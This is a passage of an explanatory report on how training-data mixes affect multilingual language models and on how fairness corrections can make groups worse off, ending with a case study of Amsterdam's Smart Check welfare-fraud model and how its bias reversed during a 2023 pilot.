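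Their own method, UniMax, divides training equally among languages but caps the number of passes over any language's text. With a cap of four, the smaller language in the example above would get 4% of the training. Bergmanis and colleagues were more cautious, repeating text in scarce languages at most about 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, compared with 397 billion for English. They also gave all languages equal shares at the beginning and end of training.

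A larger share of the training data can even hurt the language that receives it. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) limited the Arabic text to 200 million tokens and mixed in different amounts of English. Their smallest model predicted new Arabic text best when it trained on Arabic alone. The best Arabic share was 33% for a model with 380 million parameters and 10% for one with 1.43 billion. The larger models trained for longer, so even 10% meant up to 50 passes over the Arabic. Mixing in English lowered the loss on Arabic as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would have. Raising the Arabic share above the best level is therefore over-correction even if only Arabic speakers are considered.

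### The curse of multilinguality

Languages in one model share its parameters. Some of what the model learns from one language, such as facts, names and common sentence patterns, helps with others. Other knowledge, such as most vocabulary, is specific to one language and takes up capacity that another could have used. In a model of fixed size, adding languages therefore tends to help small languages at first and then make results worse for all languages.

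In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used the term "curse of multilinguality" for the accuracy a model of fixed size eventually loses as it is trained on more languages. They trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy improved between 7 and 15 languages, especially for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu, and then declined for all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. When they enlarged the model, the 30-language version caught up with the 7-language one, but an even larger 100-language version still scored lower.

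Conneau and colleagues partly blame the vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can use, which they kept at 150,000 for every model. When a language has few tokens of its own, the software has to cut its words into small pieces. The same sentence can then take several times as many tokens, as Bergmanis and colleagues point out, which makes it more expensive to process and leaves less room for the rest of a conversation.

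In a training run of fixed length, adding a language takes up training time as well as model capacity. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, separated these two effects for 252 languages by keeping all of each language's own text and adding text from ten others. For languages with only 1 million tokens, the added text helped as much as up to 33% more of their own text if the other languages were similar, and up to 22% more if they were not. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt as much as losing 63% of their own text, or 88% in the smallest models. Since none of their own text was removed, the likely cause is limited capacity. But the largest of these models had 45 million parameters, and TildeOpen has more than 600 times as many.

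The trade-off looks milder in larger models. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, with English always at 40% of the data. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers boosted the scarce languages with α of about 0.3, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. In natural proportions, the added languages get very little of the training, so the first result is only limited reassurance.

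Foroutan and colleagues suggest that boosting scarce languages does harm partly because the text available in those languages is often poor. Chung and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in one version of mC4 were proper Marathi. Boosting Marathi would have repeated the other 60% too.

Languages with little training data don't always benefit from sharing a model, either. *MGhana-ST* (2026) compared separate speech translation models for four Ghanaian language varieties with one joint model. Ga and Twi did about as well in the joint model, but Ewe fell from 15.5 to 8.5 and Fante from 47.6 to 42.5 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. Fante had the least data. Ewe was the least related to the others, but its recordings also came from a different source, which may explain some of the drop.

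### How much larger the model has to be

If capacity is the problem, a developer can buy more of it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much from 774 training experiments. Their formula extends the scaling model of the previous section to include the size of the model and the number of languages:

loss for a language = A · K^0.11 / N^a + B · K^(−0.04) / D^b + constant

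K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text in a given language. The experiments determine A, B, a and b. The first term grows with the number of languages, because they share the model's capacity, and shrinks as the model gets larger. The small negative exponent in the second term means that the model needs slightly less text in each language when it also trains on others.

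To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss, the model must be 1.4 times as large and the total training text 2.74 times as long. Each language then needs 32% less text. The computing needed for training rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the computing. The shared model uses only about 4% less computing than this for training, and it uses roughly 40% more than one of the separate models for each token it processes when it runs.

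These are averages, and some combinations of languages work much better than others. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. English itself lost the most efficiency from multilingual training.

Many newer models add capacity through a mixture of experts. The model contains many subnetworks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so developers can add experts without much extra computing per token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, expanded models from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language the same. The average loss on the original 12 languages rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in a model with 32 experts, a reduction of 83%. On text from other sources, the reduction was smaller, between 20% and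 62%.

A model can give more capacity to languages with little training data without taking it from languages with plenty. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) steered more expert capacity towards languages with little data and found that performance in English need not decline. Simply cutting English text did not produce the same gains.

In post-training, too, crowding appears to be less of a problem for larger models. *English Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding languages at that stage generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline in performance was on one of two tasks, in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters).

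The amount of computing needed depends on the standard. Dag and colleagues estimated what it would take to expand one of their models from 50 languages to 200:

- Restoring the average loss on the original 50 takes 1.92 times the original computing, but 32 of the 50 are still worse off than before.
- Leaving none of the 50 worse off takes 2.32 times in one setup, though a cheaper one may exist.

In this case, a no-harm rule requires about a fifth more than a rule that protects only the average. The models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial ones.

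### What extra computing can't buy

The formula of Longpre and colleagues assumes equal amounts of text for every language and ignores repetition. Many languages don't have enough text for that, and a larger model can make the shortage worse because, as Chai and Xiong found, larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text. Someone has to write, record or digitise more of the language, or at least clean up what exists. Text in other languages can fill part of the gap, as English did for Arabic, but it can't supply words and expressions unique to a language such as Yoruba.

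A developer who spends 2.32 times as much on computing to add 150 languages can truthfully say that the original 50 are no worse off than in the old model. But spending the same amount on those 50 alone would probably have improved the model's performance in them. The expansion therefore satisfies a no-harm rule if the baseline is the old model, but probably not if the baseline is the best model the same money could have bought for the original languages.

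A scaling law also cannot determine how much each language should count. The method in *ShapleyLaw* (2026) calculates the best mix of languages only after someone supplies a weight for each one. UniMax aims to treat languages equally, but if a language with 1 million speakers and one with 100 million get equal weights, each speaker of the first gets 100 times as much weight as each speaker of the second. Weighting by number of speakers would give the smaller language 1% of the total, the same share it gets at α = 1 in the two-language example.

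## Equality reached by making some people worse off

When a developer gives Yoruba a larger share of a training run, English gets less, but the trade usually benefits Yoruba speakers. Levelling down makes one group worse off and benefits nobody. The two are easy to confuse because lowering the higher group's score narrows the gap between groups as much as raising the lower group's score by the same amount.

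### Three ways to close a gap

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 people in each group have cancer. Its software gives everyone a risk score, and people above a cut-off get a scan that settles the matter. The hospital finds 90% of the cancers in group A and 70% of those in group B, and it scans 500 healthy people from each group. It could make the detection rates equal in three ways:

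- Raise the cut-off for group A, which saves 320 scans.
- Keep the total number of scans the same but move 210 of them from A to B.
- Lower the cut-off for group B and pay for 1,020 more scans.

| | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Needless scans in A | Needless scans in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 70 | 500 | 500 |
| Raise A's cut-off | 70 | 70 | 200 | 500 |
| Move scans from A to B | 80 | 80 | 300 | 700 |
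| Pay for more scans in B | 90 | 90 | 500 | 1,500 |

Raising A's cut-off is levelling down. The hospital misses 20 more cancers in A and finds no more in B, though 300 healthy people in A avoid a needless scan. Moving scans from one group to the other is a trade-off, in which ten people with cancer lose and ten gain. Paying for more scans finds 20 more cancers, but also leads to 1,000 more needless scans in B and a larger bill.

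Which kind of change it was depends on whether B's gain required A's loss, and the figures before and after do not always show this. If the hospital had 210 scans to spare, it could have raised B to 80 without lowering A, so the ten cancers missed in A would have been a pointless loss even though B gained.

### A test for avoidable loss

One option Pareto-dominates another if no group does worse under it and at least one group does better. When a dominating option is available, the loss is avoidable. If the hospital counts only cancers found, its present system (90 and 70) dominates the levelled-down one (70 and 70). Neither the present system nor the option with 80 and 80 dominates the other, so Pareto dominance doesn't rank them. The last option dominates all the others, if the hospital can afford it.

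The answer depends on whether the hospital counts needless scans as a separate harm. If it does, the present system no longer dominates the levelled-down one, which spares 300 people a scan. The hospital would then have to decide how many needless scans are as bad as one missed cancer.

Most papers on fairness methods report overall accuracy and the size of the gap between groups, according to *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022). On a graph of those two measures, a small gap counts as a benefit in itself, so a levelled-down model can look like a sensible compromise. A graph of one group's accuracy against the other's would show that accuracy could be higher for both groups.

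### Why training for parity can level down

A common way to train for parity is to add a penalty for the gap:

training objective = average loss + λ × (detection rate in A − detection rate in B)²

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters. (In practice the formula uses average scores, which change more smoothly than detection rates.) With detection rates of 90% for A and 70% for B, the penalty is 0.04λ. It falls to 0.01λ whether A drops to 80% or B rises to 80%. It is zero if both groups are at 90%, 70% or 0%. Since the penalty is the same in these three cases, the choice among them depends on the average loss.

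The option with the lowest average loss is often the wrong one. If a missed cancer and a needless scan each count as one error, the hospital now makes 1,040 errors. Paying for more scans raises the number to 2,020, moving scans leaves it at 1,040, and levelling down cuts it to 760. A program that flagged nobody would make only 200 errors and be 99% accurate and perfectly equal, but it would find no cancers.

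Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give a more general explanation. A model is unsure about some people in every group, and changing its decisions about them reduces accuracy only slightly. To close a gap by raising B alone, a developer has to change decisions about which the model is more confident, which reduces accuracy more than raising B a little and lowering A a little. They cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that adjusting both groups is the most accurate way to reach parity when the model's confidence is well founded.

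Equalised odds leaves the hospital even less choice, because it requires equal false alarm rates as well as equal detection rates. With 500 needless scans in each group, the hospital can find 90 cancers in A but only 70 in B. If the hospital keeps the number of needless scans the same, it must reduce the number of cancers it finds in A to 70 to meet equalised odds. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found this pattern in a method that adjusts cut-offs after training, with accuracy falling by a similar amount in every group.

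Large image models pose a further problem because they can fit their training photographs almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any performance gap between groups in the training data for a fairness penalty to correct. The gap appears on new photographs. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some fairness methods disturb the training and make the model worse for everyone. This can also narrow the gap, since a model that guesses at random is equally bad for all groups.

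### What happened to photographs and X-rays

Zietlow and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared how well the models recognised 13 attributes, such as glasses, hats and smiles, in photographs of men and women. For photographs that show a given attribute, the table gives the percentage in which the model detected it, averaged over all 13. The starting points differ because the methods were built on different models.

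| Method | Better-served sex | Worse-served sex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Penalty using blends of the two groups' images | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Adding artificial images | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Reweighting | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Separate outputs for men and women | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |

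Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, fell for both sexes under all five methods, although the last column alone suggests that all five worked. The two penalties made detection much worse for both sexes. Adding artificial images was almost a textbook case of levelling down, while reweighting involved a real trade-off. Separate outputs raised detection for both sexes but also caused more false alarms.

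Zietlow and colleagues also tried generating new faces by blending photographs with the same label, adding more for whichever group was doing worst on photographs held back from training. Accuracy for the worse-served sex rose only from 90.1% to 90.4%. Detection for that sex fell slightly, and the gap in detection widened from 12.5 to 14.3 points. When they applied the method to four groups (each sex with and without the attribute), accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, a trade many developers would accept.

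Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, ran a similar test on two large collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to detect fractures, collapsed lungs or the absence of any disease, and compared the results by patients' ethnicity, sex and age. For three methods that penalise differences between groups, they increased the penalty step by step from zero. With a heavy enough penalty, detection and false-alarm rates no longer differed between ethnic groups. But the models were much worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and their risk estimates were less reliable. No group benefited at any step, except where fewer errors of one kind came with more of the other.

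Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than balancing the data. The labels may also have been part of the problem. Software had extracted them from doctors' written reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no disease and found that only 64.1% were marked correctly. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Equalising error rates measured against such labels doesn't guarantee that the true error rates are equal.

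### The argument against parity as a target

Russell worked on both the image experiments and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, which turns findings of this kind into an argument:

1. Parity measures record only the difference between groups, so closing a gap from above scores as well as closing it from below.
2. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the measure, and this tends to lower results for the better-served group.
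3. Much of that loss does nothing for the other group. In an imagined lung cancer system, a developer first raises detection for Black patients until any further gain would cost too much accuracy. Lowering detection for white patients is a separate, optional step.
4. Where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in diagnosis, the loss harms people.
5. A harm that helps nobody directly needs a justification. Either equality outweighs everything else, which few egalitarians believe, or the loss has indirect benefits, which developers rarely try to show.
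6. Developers should therefore stop levelling down by default, and set minimum rates for every group instead.

Making some people worse off can indirectly benefit others. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly make a model perform worse for its best-served group, to press the company that wants to use it into improving it for everyone. But that requires a deliberate plan, which a penalty in a training program does not provide.

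The third premise is the most open to challenge. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, the worse-served group gained while the other lost, but they concede that these results alone don't show whether the loss was necessary. They then tried setting minimum rates for a model that uses census data to predict who earns over $50,000. Lowering the rate for men does not help the model meet a minimum. The share of women predicted to be high earners rose to match the men's share, which did not fall.

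This reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, and the results were measured on the same data used to set the cut-offs, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Predicting a high income for more people also uses no extra resources, whereas a bank with a fixed amount to lend can't approve more women without turning down some men, and raising detection in group B to 90% took 1,020 more scans. The argument is strongest where more favourable decisions cost little, or where someone will pay for them.

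Every group can meet a minimum rate without all the rates being equal. If the hospital required 85% detection in every group, it would have to improve B's rate but could leave A's alone, and a gap of five points would remain. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the correction can stop once B reaches it.

### How common is it?

More recent work suggests that levelling down is common with some methods and avoidable with others. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image datasets. They first tuned an ordinary model carefully, because a poor baseline makes any fairness method look good. They then chose the version of each method that did the least harm to either group.

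Even so, penalizing the gap between the groups left both worse off on five of the seven datasets. The losses were much smaller than in the 2022 experiments, with the less accurate group losing at most about two percentage points. Resampling helped both groups on two datasets and hurt both on two others. The best method randomly distorts the training images to make them more varied, and was not designed for fairness. The researchers classified it as improving results for both groups on all seven datasets. The gap between the groups widened on five of them, so a developer who judged the method by parity would have rejected it on those five.

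With records in tables, such as credit files, the disadvantaged group usually seems to gain while the advantaged group loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 32 two-group tasks, including predictions of credit risk and reoffending. Across the 256 combinations, the disadvantaged group received significantly more favourable decisions in 64% and significantly fewer in 3%. The advantaged group received significantly fewer in 52% and significantly more in 7%. Reweighting, for example, raised the average rate of favourable decisions for disadvantaged groups from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered it for advantaged groups from 48.9% to 44.6%.

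Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not level down. But when they applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable decisions rose by only about one percentage point. Part of the advantaged group's loss is therefore unnecessary wherever decision-makers can make a few more favourable decisions, and that part is levelling down as Mittelstadt and colleagues define it.

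The problem also arises outside the laboratory. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to even out who sees housing advertisements. The settlement compares each group's share of an advertisement's showings with a target share. Suppose the target is half for men and half for women, and an advertisement is shown 400 times to men and 600 times to women. Meta could comply by cutting the women's showings to 400, which would not help any men find housing.

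In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction made the audiences more even, but the same budget reached fewer people. When they instead split each advertisement's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost.

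Developers can also choose a rule that rules out levelling down from the start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining parity with a minimum baseline for each group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) analyses decisions with a separate cut-off for each group and finds that giving more weight to equality can lower a group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to the worst-off group never does.

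### Parfit's objection and two replies

The philosophical argument is older than the technical one. In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, removing an inequality makes things better in at least one respect, even when it only makes some people worse off. The hospital that finds 20 fewer cancers in group A would have improved in one respect, although no patient is better off. Parfit thought most people would find this conclusion unacceptable, and he called this objection the levelling-down objection.

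Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If people in group B have worse lives overall, the priority view could favour finding 80 cancers in each group over finding 90 in group A and 70 in group B. It could never favour reducing group A's number to 70, because nobody would benefit.

Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, and can say that levelling down is always worse on balance. Parfit (2012) answered that a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about what counts as an improvement.

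The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect and denies that this is absurd. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection relies on the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that people already reject this assumption in other cases. Many think it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if nobody would gain from a change. If an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, unfairness could be bad in that way too.

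Temkin's argument is a serious defence of equality as a value, but it doesn't justify levelling down as a policy, because he treats equality as one value among several. To defend raising A's cut-off, the hospital would have to claim that closing the gap is worth 20 undetected cancers, and his argument doesn't support that claim.

Another reply is that the group treated worse does gain from equal treatment, even if its own burden stays the same. When a public body burdens one group more than another, it can treat that group's members as lesser citizens, and equal treatment ends that insult. US courts have accepted something like this. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that discrimination injures people partly by stigmatising them, so taking a benefit away from the favoured group could be a remedy. They also cite *Palmer v. Thompson*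 (1971), which shows the danger of this remedy. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them, and the Court allowed it. Everyone lost the pools, and the closure, if anything, made the insult to Black residents worse.

The reply is most convincing for burdens that carry an accusation, such as the wrongful welfare investigations that Amsterdam chose to spread evenly between groups. It is much weaker for cancer screening, where missing a tumour does far more harm than knowing that another group's detection rate is higher. Even for accusations, a public body could end the insult without harming anyone else by reducing wrongful investigations of the overburdened group, so the reply supports levelling down only when such a reduction isn't possible.

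## When a correction reverses the bias: Amsterdam's welfare screening

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data. In a 2023 pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often instead, and the city abandoned the model. The published results don't establish that the reweighting caused the reversal, although it looks like over-correction.

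### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. This can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

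Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. The city also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

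According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide. A flag therefore did not lead automatically to a refusal.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

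Amsterdam chose a type of model whose calculations staff can inspect, and gave it 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model used the 15 features to calculate a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

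The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city conceded that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply it to one group, the model would learn to do the same.

### Four measures of wrongful suspicion

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, men were 14% more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

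These comparisons use only one of several possible measures. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those with nothing to find | 43.88% | 25.86% |
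| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. A flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be innocent than a flagged non-Dutch applicant, even though the model was much more likely to flag an innocent applicant who was not Dutch than one who was.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that mainly a measure of efficiency. Under the city's standard, a correction goes too far when the group that used to have the lower false positive share ends up with the higher one.

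The chosen measure has a weakness because it divides false positives by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigation. If two groups have equal false positive shares, people whose applications don't need investigation are more likely to be wrongly flagged in the group where they make up a smaller proportion.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

The published percentages are enough to work out how many people in each group had nothing to find. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by that fraction, so the fraction is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0%, for Dutch applicants. The remaining 59.7% and 47.0% are the base rates, meaning the fractions of each group that staff judged worth investigating. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were roughly these:

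| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Nothing to find, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Nothing to find, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

The model therefore detected 59% of the non-Dutch applications that were worth investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones.

The different base rates don't show that non-Dutch residents make more mistakes on their applications. The label depended on the judgement of staff, and both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so these cases can't be typical of all applications. But with these base rates, no model can equalise both the false positive share and innocent people's chance of a flag across the two groups, unless it never flags an innocent person. If that chance were 30% in both groups, the false positive share would be 12.1% for non-Dutch applicants and 15.9%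 for Dutch ones.

The best-known impossibility result concerns the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the detection rate. In any group,

false positive rate = detection rate × b/(1−b) × d/(1−d)

where b is the base rate and d is the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants this comes to 0.592 × 1.48 × 0.5, or about 44%, as in the table of measures. If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false discovery rate but different base rates, the formula must give them different false positive rates. So no model can make all three equal when base rates differ, unless it makes no wrongful flags or no correct ones.

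The result rules out exact equality on all three measures at once, but a model could still equalise some of them or improve on all of them. Even in Amsterdam's data, a model could equalise three of the four measures in the first table. If it flagged 34.58% of each group and wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the false discovery rate would be 39.6% for both. Only the false positive rate would differ, at 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

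However, the model would flag 35% of the non-Dutch applications that were worth investigating and 34% of those that were not, so for non-Dutch applicants it would work hardly better than random selection.

Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another. Lighthouse Reports implies that it does when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, which goes further than the theorem. Suppose the city cancelled one in five of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. Their flagged share would fall to 42.4%, their false positive share to 14.1% and their false positive rate to 35.1%, all closer to the Dutch figures. Their false discovery rate would stay at 33.3%, because random cancellation would remove correct and wrongful flags in the same proportion. The city would also miss more faulty applications, but that is a separate problem. If the model also became more accurate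 for Dutch applicants, the gaps on all four measures could shrink.

The conflict does arise, though, with the correction the city wanted. If the city had cut the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70% and kept every correct flag, their false discovery rate would have dropped to 27.9%, and the gap on that measure would have grown from about 6 points to about 12.

### Reweighting by group and label

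Amsterdam weighted examples by label as well as by group, whereas ordinary reweighting gives every example from a group the same weight. The city gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom staff had not, and less weight to everyone else.

A common way to calculate such weights is to work out how many cases there would be for each combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, then divide by the actual number. In an invented example, staff judged 560 of 1,000 past cases, or 56%, worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, 56% of the 600 Western cases, or 336, would have that label. There are actually 300, so each of those gets a weight of 336 / 300, or 1.12.

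| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.12 | 336 |
| Western, nothing to find | 300 | 0.88 | 264 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, nothing to find | 140 | 1.26 | 176 |

The two groups still count for 600 and 400 in total, so their shares of the training data have not changed. The base rate was 50% for Western applicants and 65% for non-Western applicants, and it is now 56% for both. The developers then retrain the model with these weights.

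Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality, so the weights could only affect its scores through features associated with nationality. Suppose non-Western applicants tended to have more registered addresses. In the original data, having many addresses would correlate with the label "worth investigating" partly for that reason. The weights weaken this correlation, so the retrained model adds less to the score for each address, whatever the applicant's nationality. It may rely more on other features to compensate.

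Whether the weights correct the data or distort it depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, the weights remove some of that bias from the data. If non-Western applicants in these cases did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in their second language, the weights train the model to ignore a real difference. The old case files can't show which happened, because their labels record the same caseworker judgements that may have been too harsh.

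By the city's own measure the reweighting worked. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also put the model's accuracy 20% above that of the caseworkers. (Equal shares alone don't reveal whether fewer non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged or more Western ones, which would be levelling down.)

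The city had not tried to correct any other difference, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the reweighting widened that gap, possibly because parents share features that the retrained model relied on more heavily. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

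### The pilot

The city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both differences were the reverse of those in the original model.

The model also failed at its main task. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations, and that an investigation was hardly more likely than before to turn up a faulty application. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded in its own evaluation that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

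These accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because it isn't clear what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no human results from the same period to compare. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model outperformed the old method depends on a comparison with different applicants from an earlier period.

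Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the council agreed in April 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing but admitted that the city could not be certain that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

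### What reversed the bias?

Lighthouse Reports compares the reweighted model's results in the pilot with the original model's results in the earlier test. Both the model and the applicants changed between the two, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in results.

The extra investigations are the easiest part to explain. Wrongful flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, as happens when a threshold is too low. The training data made such a mistake likely. Suppose that scores were accurate probabilities in data where half the cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a chance of about 9%, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only applications that were more likely than not to be worth investigating. The original model's published results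 could not have exposed the problem, because about half of the cases used to calculate them were worth investigating.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have restored the balance between groups. Two groups can have equal fractions of innocent people above one threshold and unequal fractions above another, so the low threshold may have contributed to the reversal. Determining whether it did would require results at several thresholds.

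The reweighting can't fully explain the reversal, and the best evidence is the figures for men and women. The city's weights took no account of sex. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage, but in the pilot the same model put women at a disadvantage. Something other than the weights must have caused the difference, such as the mix of applicants, the way staff judged the flagged cases, or chance.

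For nationality the reweighting probably did matter. It had brought the two groups close to parity on the earlier applications, so even a modest change in who applied could have produced a bias against Dutch nationals. With the same change, the original model might have treated the two groups roughly equally, in which case the city's correction was the right size for the applicants of 2021 but too large for those of 2023. Running both versions on the pilot's applications and comparing the gaps would show whether this happened.

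When the city checked its old process for bias, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups as in the pilot. The first model had the opposite bias even though it had learned from the caseworkers' investigations. This can happen because, if caseworkers investigate many women on weak grounds, a larger share of the investigations of women find nothing, and a model trained on the outcomes associates features common among women with low risk. Something about the applications of women and Dutch nationals may have misled both the caseworkers and, later, the pilot model, but nobody has shown what it was.

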